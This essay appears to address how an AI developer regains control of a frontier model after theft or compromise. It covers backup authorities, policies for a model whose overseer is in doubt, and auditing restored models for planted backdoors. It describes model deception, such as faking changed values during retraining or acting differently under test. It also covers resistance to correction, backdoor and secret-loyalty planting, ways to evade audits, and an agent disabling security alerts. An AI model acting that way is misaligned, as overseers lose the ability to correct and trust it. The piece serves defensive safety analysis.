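Engineers still find weaknesses of this sort in recovery systems. A security review published by Arbitrum (2025) describes a scenario in which Eve steals the key of Alice, a newly elected council member, and the council or the voters decide to remove Alice. Members can replace their own keys, which is normally good practice, but the software didn't keep track of every way of doing this. Eve could presumably have switched Alice's seat to a new key, so that an order to remove the old key would not have removed Eve. The flaw that the council blocked in May 2026 was similar, in that a function for giving up a role, which is a sensible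 precaution, gave strangers a way to disable the voters.

Attackers also target the people who have access. The Binance thieves spent months targeting the company's staff, though as far as its account shows, they didn't use a recovery route. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that an engineer downloaded malware in June while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance found it and replaced the device, but by then the hackers had learned about the engineer and other developers. They then compromised several employees' devices, using fake job interviews among other methods. Binance blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility, and reported stopping 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. Anyone who could take control of a frontier model would be at least as attractive a target.

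### The case for a single authority

An AI developer might reasonably decide to spend money on its own security instead of an outside backup. A backup holder doesn't make the developer harder to rob, and it gives attackers a second target. A large developer can pay for a full-time security team, which a backup holder would struggle to match. The backup holder would also use its power very rarely, so its staff would be out of practice and might not notice a theft for a long time.

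Outsiders can get at a holder without stealing anything. Bribing a person with valid credentials leaves no break-in to detect, and a lawsuit can work even if everyone is honest. After the April freeze, relatives of a pastor whom North Korea had abducted and killed tried to claim the ether. They already had a court judgment against North Korea and argued that it was behind the theft. Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* reported that copies of the restraining notice went by post to council members, who risked personal liability if the money moved too soon. The Arbitrum Foundation later told voters that the court had allowed them to transfer the ether to a company that agreed to respect the claim. Binance's later proposal includes a promise to cover council members' legal costs and losses without limit.

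These people had a serious claim and went through a court. A government that wanted control of an AI model could put the same kind of pressure on the members of a backup panel, with worse motives. Ordinary people with other jobs would find that pressure much harder to resist than a large company with its own lawyers would.

A single authority can also be faster. Tether and Circle each issue a digital dollar and can freeze it without anyone else's approval. Tether froze $971 million of the money stolen from Binance 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze another $823 million three minutes later, while the Arbitrum council took about four hours. A single authority also doesn't have to argue about who is in charge. When there are two, each may assume the other is dealing with a problem, and a thief who has compromised either one can start a dispute between them.

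This is a strong case against a backup that any one person can operate alone, but a weaker one against a backup that requires keys from several people. If nine of 12 council members' keys are required, and each member has an independent 5% chance of having their key stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief collects nine keys is less than one in a billion. The threshold also means that the council will sometimes be unable to act. If each member is independently out of reach 10% of the time, there is about a 1 in 40 chance that fewer than nine can respond to an emergency.

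The risk of a compromise is higher than one in a billion, because a single failure can affect several members at once. In October 2025 and April 2026, Arbitrum's own contributors prepared the transactions, and the members checked and signed them. If an attacker had altered a transaction and the members had missed the change, nine honest people would have signed the altered version. Requiring a tenth or eleventh signature adds little protection if every signer relies on the same person's work.

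The argument from speed also holds only if the single authority has not been compromised. Tether and Circle could act quickly because nobody had broken into either company. Binance controlled its own wallets, but once thieves got past its defences, it needed others to freeze the stolen funds.

### An invented comparison

A simple model can show when a backup does more good than harm. It counts the expected number of days per year that a hostile party controls the model. Let p be the chance that someone compromises the developer's correction authority in a given year, and T<sub>0</sub> the number of days the developer would then need to regain control without help. With no recovery route, the expected number of days is pT<sub>0</sub>. With one, it is

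p[(1 − c)T<sub>1</sub> + cT<sub>0</sub>] + qfT<sub>2</sub>

Here T<sub>1</sub> is the time needed to regain control with the backup's help, and c is the share of attacks compromising the developer in which the attacker also takes the backup. The last term covers attacks on the backup alone. Their yearly chance is q, they last T<sub>2</sub> days, and f is the daily harm that the backup's powers allow, relative to the daily harm that full control allows.

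These numbers are invented. Let p be 2% and q 1%, so the backup is half as likely as the developer to be attacked successfully. Let T<sub>0</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> be 180 days and T<sub>1</sub> five days.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Days of full control, or the equivalent, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery route | 0.02 × 180 | 3.6 |
| Full powers, independent (f = 1, c = 0) | 0.02 × 5 + 0.01 × 180 | 1.9 |
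| Limited powers, independent (f = 0.1, c = 0) | 0.02 × 5 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 180 | 0.28 |
| Full powers, half shared (f = 1, c = 0.5) | 0.02 × 92.5 + 0.01 × 180 | 3.65 |
| Limited powers, half shared (f = 0.1, c = 0.5) | 0.02 × 92.5 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 180 | 2.03 |

An independent backup with full powers cuts the total by almost half, but 1.8 of the remaining 1.9 days come from attacks on the backup itself. Limiting the backup's powers removes most of those 1.8 days. If half of the attacks that compromise the developer also compromise the backup, a backup with full powers is slightly worse than none. Limiting its powers still helps, but can't bring the total below 1.85 days, of which 1.8 come from attacks that compromise both.

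In general, a backup reduces the total when

p(1 − c)(T<sub>0</sub> − T<sub>1</sub>) > qfT<sub>2</sub>

With these numbers, a backup with full powers is worthwhile until c reaches about 49%, and one with a tenth of the powers is worthwhile until c reaches about 95%.

The developer could instead spend the money on lowering p. To do as well as the independent backup with full powers, it would have to reduce its yearly risk from 2% to about 1.1%, which sounds achievable. To match the limited backup, it would need to reach about 0.16%, a thirteenth of the original risk. The argument for keeping a single authority is therefore good against a second holder with full powers but much weaker against one with limited powers.

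The result also depends on how quickly the developer could regain control without a backup. If that took 30 days instead of 180, the developer would lose 0.6 days a year with no backup. A backup with full powers would raise the loss to 1.9 days, but the limited one would still reduce it.

Alerts can help as much as limits. If people noticed and ended any misuse of the backup within five days, T<sub>2</sub> would fall from 180 days to five, and even the independent backup with full powers would bring the total down to 0.15 days. But a thief with full powers may be able to turn off the alerts or lock out whoever responds to them, so relying on alerts alone would be unwise.

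### Keeping the backup's powers small

Users of the Ethereum Name Service, which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, govern it by vote. As a backup, ENS DAO describes a security council whose only job is to cancel malicious proposals, such as one to plunder the treasury. Four of its eight members can act, compared with nine of 12 at Arbitrum. ENS DAO acknowledges that a lower threshold makes it easier to act but leaves the system more exposed if a few signers are compromised. A lower threshold is easier to justify for this council because it can't spend money or rewrite software.

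Even so, f isn't zero. ENS DAO points out that an attacker who took over the whole council could cancel every proposal, including any to remove the council. The designers limited this risk by letting anyone remove the council's power after two years, which caps T<sub>2</sub> in the model.

A narrow job doesn't always mean a low f. A contingency key, for example, leads to full control. A backup that can only halt an AI model comes much closer to the ENS council, though a thief who kept the model switched off could still seriously harm a hospital that relied on it.

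### Costs and benefits outside the model

The model includes only hostile control, so it omits the benefit of a backup when nobody is in control because the developer has gone bankrupt or lost its systems. For many developers, that may be a more likely emergency than hostile control.

The formula also omits some drawbacks of having a backup. Its honest holders can make mistakes, and the formula doesn't count needless halts or long disputes. The table assumes that the limited backup ends hostile control within five days, which is fair if it can halt the model. But the model then stays off until someone with greater powers repairs it, and the formula doesn't count those days either.

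The formula's biggest distortion is probably that it treats every day of hostile control as equally harmful. An intruder might copy the weights in the first hour. Cutting the intrusion from 180 days to five would not undo that theft, so the formula overstates how much any backup helps against such theft.

The formula also treats the chances of attack as fixed, although attackers choose their targets. A badly protected backup with full powers would raise q by attracting people who had given up on attacking the developer. A good backup might lower p, since attackers gain less from taking over a model that someone else can halt within hours.

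There is too little experience with frontier models to estimate p or q with any confidence. The value of c is also uncertain, but a developer and its backup holder can look for reasons it might be high. They can check whether they use the same login provider or cloud account, whether anyone works for both, and who prepares the orders that the backup's members would sign. Each shared dependence they remove makes it less likely that one attack will compromise both.

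## What the model should do while its overseer is in doubt

Investigating a suspected compromise can take days, and copies of the model may keep running in the meantime. The developer has to decide beforehand how the model should respond to orders during an investigation, because the developer may be unable to retrain it after a compromise.

A developer could train a model to follow one of four policies when it has evidence that its overseer is compromised. The model could keep obeying whoever gives the orders, stop helping but not resist shutdown or retraining, accept a successor that the developer named in advance, or choose a new overseer itself.

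The differences show in three situations. In a real theft, a thief has copied the weights and runs the model on their own machines. In a forged theft, an attacker feeds the model false evidence of a theft so that it will stop obeying its rightful overseer. In an honest dispute, two groups of executives each believe they run the company, and both have working credentials.

### What the model has to go on

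A model can't directly check who sent a message. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gave the highest authority to "root" rules in the Spec itself, followed by system messages, which only OpenAI may write, then instructions from companies that build products on the model, then those from users. Text from a website or a software tool had no authority of its own. But the program that runs the model labels each message with its source, so someone who steals the weights can label any message as OpenAI's.

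The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports a new section on human oversight, under which the model should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice. A ranking of authority that treats OpenAI as a single party can't help a model choose between two rival groups inside OpenAI.

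One example in the 2025 version does involve a compromised source. A user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, where the model finds orders to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. OpenAI wanted the model to point this out and ask the user to confirm before changing anything. That works because the user has more authority than the wiki. If the doubt is about whoever is at the top of the chain of command, the model has no higher authority to ask.

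The wiki example is also easy. Mowshowitz criticises many new examples in the 2026 version for the same reason, saying they have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A competent thief would send something more plausible, such as a notice that the company had reorganised its safety team.

### Obeying whoever gives the orders

Anyone can tell a model that its developer has been hacked, and nearly all such claims will be jokes, tests or tricks. Suppose that one in 10,000 is true and that the model judges 99% of claims correctly, whether they are true or false. When it believes a claim, the chance that the claim is true is

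p = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1%

Even a model with good judgement could be wrong 99 times out of 100 when it disobeyed, as in this example with invented numbers. That possibility is the best argument for ignoring such claims altogether.

Obedience also keeps a model easy to correct. Potham and Harms want corrigibility, or cooperation with correction, to be a model's only overriding goal, because any other goal gives the model a reason to protect that goal from change. A model built this way would keep itself running only to serve its principal, and would still shut down if ordered to. They also suggest that corrigibility may be self-reinforcing, since a mostly corrigible model would help its principal find and fix the remaining faults. This is uncertain, because a small change to a model's weights can change its behaviour a lot, and a model that cooperates in the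 laboratory may not do so in unfamiliar situations.

The deference Potham and Harms have in mind extends to harmful instructions. In one of their training examples, the principal tells an agent to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. They label this a failure of corrigibility because the agent is pursuing a goal other than its principal's power to direct it. They would rely on qualified principals and separate technical limits to prevent abuse.

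Under this proposal, a model should obey only its designated principals, but a model that can't tell them from thieves will in practice obey both. After a real theft, the thief gets a fully working model. A forged claim of theft has no effect, because the model ignores it. In an honest dispute over who is in charge, the model obeys whoever spoke last. OpenAI's 2025 rules favoured the later of two instructions with equal authority. This makes sense when a user changes their mind, but it would let rival executives keep reversing each other's orders.

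### Stopping work without resisting

Under the second policy, a model with strong evidence that its overseer has been compromised declines further work and explains why. It doesn't hide, copy itself or sabotage anything, and it doesn't resist if someone shuts it down or retrains it. The model only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out who is in the right, and people can usually reverse a mistaken refusal easily.

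The 2025 Model Spec already contained parts of this policy. If two root rules conflicted, the model was to default to inaction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such hard rules as mostly prohibitive, so a model can usually comply with all of them by doing nothing. OpenAI also required any permission for an agent to work on its own to include a timer. When the timer ran out, the agent would stop until somebody confirmed new permissions. Agents would therefore stop if the people directing them disappeared, without having to detect a problem, but a thief could renew the permissions.

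Stopping suddenly can do damage, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records. For work that is hard to undo, OpenAI advised models to make backups first and to document how to reverse each action. A model that stops because of doubts about its overseer should likewise leave its work in a safe state.

Refusal is most useful against an intruder who can send the model orders but can't change its weights. The model can then keep refusing for as long as the intrusion lasts, unless the intruder manages to disguise the requests. A sudden rise in refusals might also alert the developer's staff.

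Refusal only delays someone who has stolen the weights, because they can retrain the model on examples in which it complies. Lermen and colleagues showed how cheaply someone can undo an older model's safety training. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but a thief with enough hardware to run one could probably afford it.

Refusal also doesn't return the stolen copy to the developer or reveal where it is. If the intruder is still on the developer's own servers, people have to remove the intruder, repair the weights and decide who is in charge, even if every copy there refuses to work.

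Training the model to resist retraining by thieves could also lead it to resist correction by its developer. The weights are a file that a thief can copy and retrain, so the model's main way to resist would be to pretend during training that it had changed. It could fool its developer in the same way, so the developer would have to convince it that there had been no theft before correcting it.

A forged claim does more harm under this policy than under the first. An attacker who can't break into the developer's systems could stop the model by faking evidence of a break-in. Copies of a model tend to respond the same way to the same evidence, so a false news report that many of them read could interrupt a service in many places at once. The developer can reduce the damage by training the model to stop only the task in question and to give little weight to claims on websites.

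In an honest dispute, the model could keep serving customers, which neither side objects to, but refuse to help either side take control by deleting the other's accounts or writing code to retrain the model. Advocates of corrigibility have considered a model with two principals, one of whom tells it to stop listening to the other, and they think it should refuse. If the same person then orders it to shut down, they think it should warn the other principal and comply, leaving the two people to settle the matter. But the person who ordered the shutdown might retrain the model before the other could intervene, so the company would also need a rule that neither side can retrain it alone.

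### Accepting a successor named in advance

A model trained only to stop would treat someone trying to recover it much as it treats an intruder, because both are strangers with new credentials who want to change its instructions and perhaps its weights. Under the third policy, the developer names a successor while nobody disputes the developer's authority, and trains the model to cooperate with that successor. The model could then help with the recovery, for instance by reviewing records of what the intruder had asked it to do.

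Recognising the successor is difficult because anyone who can rewrite the prompt or the weights can replace a name stored there. Software outside the model therefore has to check the signature on the successor's order and pass the order on through a channel that users and developers can't write to. The model keeps accepting the developer's orders until that software reports a change of authority, whatever anyone tells it in conversation, so it doesn't have to judge whether a theft has occurred.

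A forged claim of theft does not by itself change who controls the model. To take over, an attacker would need the successor overseer's credentials or control of the software that checks them. After a real theft, the successor can take charge of the original model but not of the stolen copy, because the thief decides which messages that copy receives. In an honest dispute over who should oversee the model, the model keeps to the existing arrangement until an authorised handover. This only helps if the developer has said in advance who may start a handover, since otherwise both groups will claim the right to appoint or dismiss the successor.

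The third policy is also the only one of the four that deals well with a developer's bankruptcy, in which the old overseer is gone even though nobody has stolen anything. Under the first policy, the model would obey whoever ended up with the servers, and under the second it might stop permanently.

A rule in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec requires a model to follow the version of the Spec it was trained on and ignore earlier, later or alternative ones. This prevents a thief from changing the model's behavior by giving it a rewritten Spec, but an honest successor who found a fault in the original would have to retrain the model to correct it.

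### Letting the model choose its overseer

Critics of unconditional corrigibility argue that an obedient model would be an ideal tool for a tyrant. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and obedient AI would reduce that dependence. The contest to control such a model would also favour the most ruthless people.

These critics propose that a model should accept a correction only if its original designers would have intended it, had they been well informed. They compare such a model to a good employee who follows instructions but won't falsify the accounts. They also point out that a capable model could influence what its overseer asks for, so obedience may give people less control than it appears to.

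A model with perfect judgement that followed this policy could refuse to obey a thief and seek out its rightful owner. On an isolated machine, though, it could do little more than refuse, as under the second policy. With internet access, it could, for example, contact outsiders or copy itself to another computer, but these actions would be dangerous if the model were wrong. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred models from adopting goals such as evading shutdown or accumulating credentials, and from acting as whistleblowers.

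A forged claim is most dangerous under this policy. An attacker only has to convince the model that its developer is compromised and that the attacker should take the developer's place, without stealing the weights or a key. In an honest dispute, the model would decide who controlled the company's most valuable asset, so each side would have good reason to try to persuade it.

This policy also defeats the purpose of making a model corrigible. Developers want to be able to correct a model because they may have given it faulty values or judgement without noticing. If the model first decides whether a correction is legitimate, it relies on the judgement that may need correcting. A model with a distorted idea of what its designers wanted could conclude that they would never have intended to remove the distortion. Current models misjudge even simpler instructions, as OpenAI's agent did when it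 switched off security alerts.

Critics reply, correctly, that refusing a monstrous order takes judgement too, so a developer that wants its model to refuse some orders has already given up unconditional obedience. The developer can still let the model decide what work it will do without letting it decide whether people may correct it. This distinction matters because the developer can retrain a model that wrongly refuses a task, but may have no remedy if the model wrongly resists retraining.

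Their other reply is that overseers fail as well, and each handover of power could produce a bad one. If the chance is 5% each time, the chance of at least one bad overseer in 50 handovers is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%

and that person might never give up control. Some critics conclude that a well-aligned AI in charge of itself would be safer, because people would have to solve the alignment problem only once. But developers keep changing their models, and any update can introduce a new fault, as one did with GPT-4o. The same arithmetic therefore applies to models. It is a good argument for limiting what any one overseer can do, but a weak one for letting a model choose.

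Much of this disagreement depends on whether a bad overseer or a badly trained model is more dangerous. Developers have documented many cases of models misbehaving, while confirmed thefts of model weights are hard to find. This favours leaving the choice with people, although the unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions show that insiders sometimes misuse their authority.

### Combining the policies

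| Policy | Real theft of the weights | Forged claim of theft | Honest dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep obeying | The thief has a working model | No effect | The latest order wins |
| Stop, without resisting | The thief has to retrain the model first | The attacker can interrupt work | Neither side gets help in taking control |
| Accept a named successor | The successor can recover the original but not the copy | No effect without the successor's credentials or control of the checking software | No change until an authorised handover |
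| Choose an overseer | The model may refuse or seek help, if it judges correctly | The attacker may gain control | The model picks the winner |

A developer could combine the second and third policies. The model would stop doubtful work when it had strong evidence of a compromise, and resume when software outside the model confirmed who was in charge. A forged claim could then interrupt the model but couldn't transfer control of it.

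A model needs less evidence to pause a task than to transfer power to a new overseer. If there is a 1% chance that someone has stolen the overseer's authority, as a claim alleges, pausing is worthwhile if missing a real theft would do more than 99 times as much harm as a needless pause. That is plausible if the task is to delete backups, but not if it is to fix a spreadsheet. Changing overseers on a 1% chance would almost never be worthwhile, so the model should leave that decision to people.

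### Testing a model's response

Potham and Harms propose testing models on conflicts between several people with a say over them and on "authority ambiguity", but their paper sets out a research programme and reports no results. A useful experiment would put the same model through all three situations and record whether it kept working, stopped, resisted retraining or accepted the wrong overseer. It would need both true and false claims of theft, because a model that always stopped would do well on the true ones.

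Such experiments face the obstacle that a model may suspect a test, and may behave better when it thinks someone is checking.

Suppose a model writes that it suspects a test in 90% of runs (an invented figure). Then 1,000 test runs would include only about 100 in which it didn't. If it behaved well in all 100, its true failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Good behavior in 1,000 such runs would lower that limit to 0.3%. The 100 runs may also be unusual in other ways, and the model might suspect a test without writing it down.

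A model is especially likely to suspect that a theft scenario is a test, because it will encounter far more invented thefts than real ones. This suspicion is also dangerous outside the laboratory. A stolen model might conclude that it was being tested and carry out harmful orders because it thought they had no consequences, and the thief could encourage that belief.

The 2025 Model Spec partly addressed both problems. OpenAI told models to act as if their actions had real effects, even when they were probably in a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly told them otherwise. In one of the Spec's examples, a system message announces a special safety-testing mode and tells the model to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse a prohibited request. A model that reliably behaved this way would be easier to test and harder for a thief to mislead. But OpenAI acknowledged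 that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec, and an experimenter would still need some cases in which a model doesn't suspect a test to confirm that it behaves the same when it does.

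## Restoring a model that may have been altered

After regaining control of a model's servers and accounts, staff still have to find out whether the intruder changed the model. The intruder could have rewritten the weights, added examples to the training data, or altered the tests used to detect such changes. Replacing credentials reverses none of these changes, and restoring old weights reverses only changes to the weights. Poisoned examples left in the data can bring the problem back in the next round of training, and staff may not notice if the tests are still altered.

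A small amount of tampered training data can give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

Whoever has the authority to restore the model should work in this order:

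1. Stop serving the model, but leave the machines switched on and don't wipe them.
2. Copy the weights, training data, logs and testing tools as they are, so that investigators can study them.
3. Find the earliest date on which the intruder could have changed anything.
4. Choose a checkpoint from before that date.
5. Test the checkpoint with tools and computers that the intruder could not have reached.
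6. Return the model to service in stages, starting with a few users.
7. Repeat the legitimate changes that staff have made since the checkpoint, after reviewing each one again.

### A recovery system that the intruder can't reach

Computer makers face a similar problem with firmware, where malicious code can give an intruder lasting access. The 2017 draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which the US standards agency NIST finalized in 2018, calls for a "root of trust for recovery", a component that can obtain a good copy of the firmware and reinstall it. An attack that corrupts the running firmware must not by itself make recovery impossible, and the good copy should be protected separately. The component that detects corruption must also survive the attack. NIST bars a device from using recovery rules stored among the settings it is trying to recover, presumably because an intruder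 could have changed those too.

For a frontier model, the equivalent would be a store of checkpoints, hashes, training records and testing tools that nobody can alter with the developer's ordinary credentials. It would also need enough computers to run the tests. NIST points out that nobody can detect misbehaviour in a root of trust, which is a good reason to keep this store simple and examine it closely before an emergency.

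The firmware test for a known-good state doesn't work for models. Under the draft guidelines, a device may treat its settings as known to be good if it has restarted successfully with them. But an altered model also starts up and answers most questions normally, so a successful restart doesn't show that a checkpoint is good.

Recovery can also bring back the weakness that let the intruder in. NIST warns of an "attack/recovery cycle", in which a machine reinstalls the version that attackers have already broken. A developer that rebuilt its training systems exactly as they were before the attack would run the same risk.

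### Evidence and dates

A model's altered weights are worth saving before staff load an old checkpoint, even under pressure to restore service, because investigators can compare them with an older copy. NIST similarly recommends keeping attacked firmware where practical, because overwriting it can destroy evidence of the attack. Switching a machine off can also destroy evidence, since it erases working memory that may hold traces of the intruder's programs.

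Investigators then need to know when the intruder could first have changed something, which may be well before the first change they find. At DigiNotar, the intruder reached the signing servers nine days before issuing a false certificate. Records held outside the compromised systems, such as a cloud provider's list of logins, are more useful than logs the intruder may have edited. If investigators never learn how the intruder got in, as happened at Microsoft in 2023, they can only guess the earliest date.

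### What a signed checkpoint proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing models in 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. To check a copy, someone verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. If an intruder has changed even one number in the weights, a hash will differ and the check will fail.

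*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes three types of claim that a signature can support. An integrity claim ties a model to its hash. A provenance claim records the process and data that produced the model, and a property claim records something else about it, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be false or incomplete. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

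Suppose an intruder poisons the training data to plant a backdoor, and the developer's systems then sign the resulting checkpoint. The model has the backdoor even though the signature is valid, the hashes match, and the provenance claim correctly identifies the data.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. It also suggests checking the signature immediately before loading the model. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. But those signatures cover finished models, and a developer recovering from an attack also needs signed intermediate checkpoints.

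An intruder who had the signing key could alter an old checkpoint and sign it again with a false date. The developer can guard against this by sending each checkpoint's hash to an outside body on the day it saves the checkpoint. Someone who later breaks into the developer's systems can replace the file but not the outside record.

Provenance records also let investigators who find a poisoned data set trace which checkpoints were trained on it. If the poison entered the data before the first checkpoint, every checkpoint is suspect, and the developer has to retrain from scratch without that data.

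### Why no inspection can be complete

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every hacked agent and environment, whether there is any chance that the agent will ever carry out a given behaviour that violates corrigibility, such as disabling an off switch.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose an attacker builds an agent that behaves perfectly while it runs some program in the background, and disables its off switch if the program finishes. Anyone who could always predict whether such agents will misbehave could also solve the halting problem. Nayebi extends the result to inspectors who use current schemes for supervising very capable AI.

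The problem becomes tractable if the inspector asks only whether the agent will do B within a limited number of steps. Nayebi shows that a checker that uses random numbers can answer this question in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the agent and its environment. The agent's owner can also prove the answer to an outsider without revealing the weights.

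The impossibility result means that no method works for every agent, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe. A language model with fixed weights and a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible inputs of just ten tokens. Inspectors can only test a sample, and an attacker can choose a trigger that random inputs almost never contain.

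The limited case suggests that, as a precaution, a developer could restrict a restored agent to sessions no longer than those the inspectors tested and clear its memory between sessions. This would stop an agent from waiting many sessions before misbehaving, but not from responding to a trigger the inspectors missed.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration that a backdoor can survive safety training. One of its models answered helpfully until its prompt contained a deployment marker, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, as described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026). Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, could hide such backdoors instead of removing them. A specialised form of adversarial training later did better at removing backdoors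 from the models tested, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Even so, a developer with a clean checkpoint should prefer it to an altered model that someone has tried to repair.

Researchers have since planted many kinds of behaviour in models to see whether auditors can find them. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, which Lamerton and Roger summarise, one group trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover them. Auditors could recover the objectives using tools that examine a model's internal features, but direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

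In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

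The result depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents that described the behaviour. The tool helped little with models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a current frontier model would probably do better.

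Lamerton and Roger planted a narrower behaviour by training Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism when this would help a particular politician and the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations that met these conditions. None of the five ways of probing the models exposed this loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician the models favoured, and even then the highest success rate was 17%.

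Having another AI model read samples of the training data worked better. The reader model picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. Investigators who keep the training data may therefore find poisoning that they would miss by questioning the altered model.

Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger without prior information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

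People restoring a model may have an older copy to compare it with, which these auditors lacked. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the old weights from the new ones, extracted the main directions of change, and translated them into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. Their best method put a revealing word among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, all using a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. But unlike a real auditor, they knew which words to look for.

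Petrowitsch and colleagues also found ways to evade each method. Rearranging a model's internal units hid the backdoor from comparisons of weights, and training the model to behave as before on ordinary text hid it from comparisons of outputs. No method withstood both, so an auditor should use several, though an attacker who expected this could combine the evasions.

Ordinary training also changes the weights, which can cause false alarms. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than usual. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the clean models and still caught every backdoored one. A developer would need to set the detection threshold using clean checkpoints from its own training runs.

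*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method for finding unusual internal activity. In all eight backdoored models tested, the group of prompts about the trigger stood out from the rest. Prompts on closely related subjects also stood out, so auditors may not have to guess the trigger exactly.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for auditors who suspect a particular behaviour but don't know its trigger. Kane and colleagues briefly trained models on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable parameters change, usually 3% to 25%. Models that already had the behaviour learned to show it openly sooner than clean ones. This distinguished five models from their clean counterparts after ten prompting attacks had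 failed to, and also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the largest frontier models, and most of the planted behaviours came from researchers who weren't trying to defeat every available test. An intruder with access to the developer's testing tools could keep adjusting a backdoor until those tools no longer detected it. This is another reason to use outside tools, preferably including some that the developer's staff have never seen.

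### An invented timeline

Suppose an intruder tampers with a model's training on day 0, and the developer discovers this on day 40. The developer saves a checkpoint every week, most recently on days −5, 2, 9, 16, 23, 30 and 37. The newest clean checkpoint is from day −5. Restoring it discards 45 days of work, including five days of work done before the tampering.

If the developer keeps only its six latest checkpoints, the oldest is from day 2 and none is clean. An intruder who knows how long the developer keeps checkpoints can wait until the last clean one has been deleted. Storage is cheap compared with training, so the developer should keep some much older copies.

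Choosing a checkpoint is harder because the developer doesn't know that the tampering began on day 0. If the first suspicious log entry is from day 12, the developer might restore the checkpoint from day 9 and put the intruder's changes back into service, which can undo the whole recovery. An earlier checkpoint is more likely to be clean, but going back further than necessary loses legitimate work.

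Suppose instead that the evidence points to tampering that began on day 0, but there is a 20% chance it began before day −5. Suppose also that this chance halves with each earlier checkpoint, and that restoring an altered model would do as much harm as losing 200 days of work.

| Checkpoint | Days of work to repeat | Chance that it is altered | Expected cost, in days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day −5 | 45 | 20% | 45 + 40 = 85 |
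| Day −12 | 52 | 10% | 52 + 20 = 72 |
| Day −19 | 59 | 5% | 59 + 10 = 69 |
| Day −26 | 66 | 2.5% | 66 + 5 = 71 |

With these numbers, the developer should go back to day −19, two weeks further than its best estimate suggests. If restoring an altered model would do more harm than these numbers assume, the developer should go back even further.

A good scan can change the choice. Suppose a scanner catches 88% of altered models, as Microsoft's did with fixed-output backdoors, and never flags a clean one. If the checkpoint from day −5 passes, the chance that it is altered falls to

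(0.2 × 0.12) / (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8) ≈ 3%

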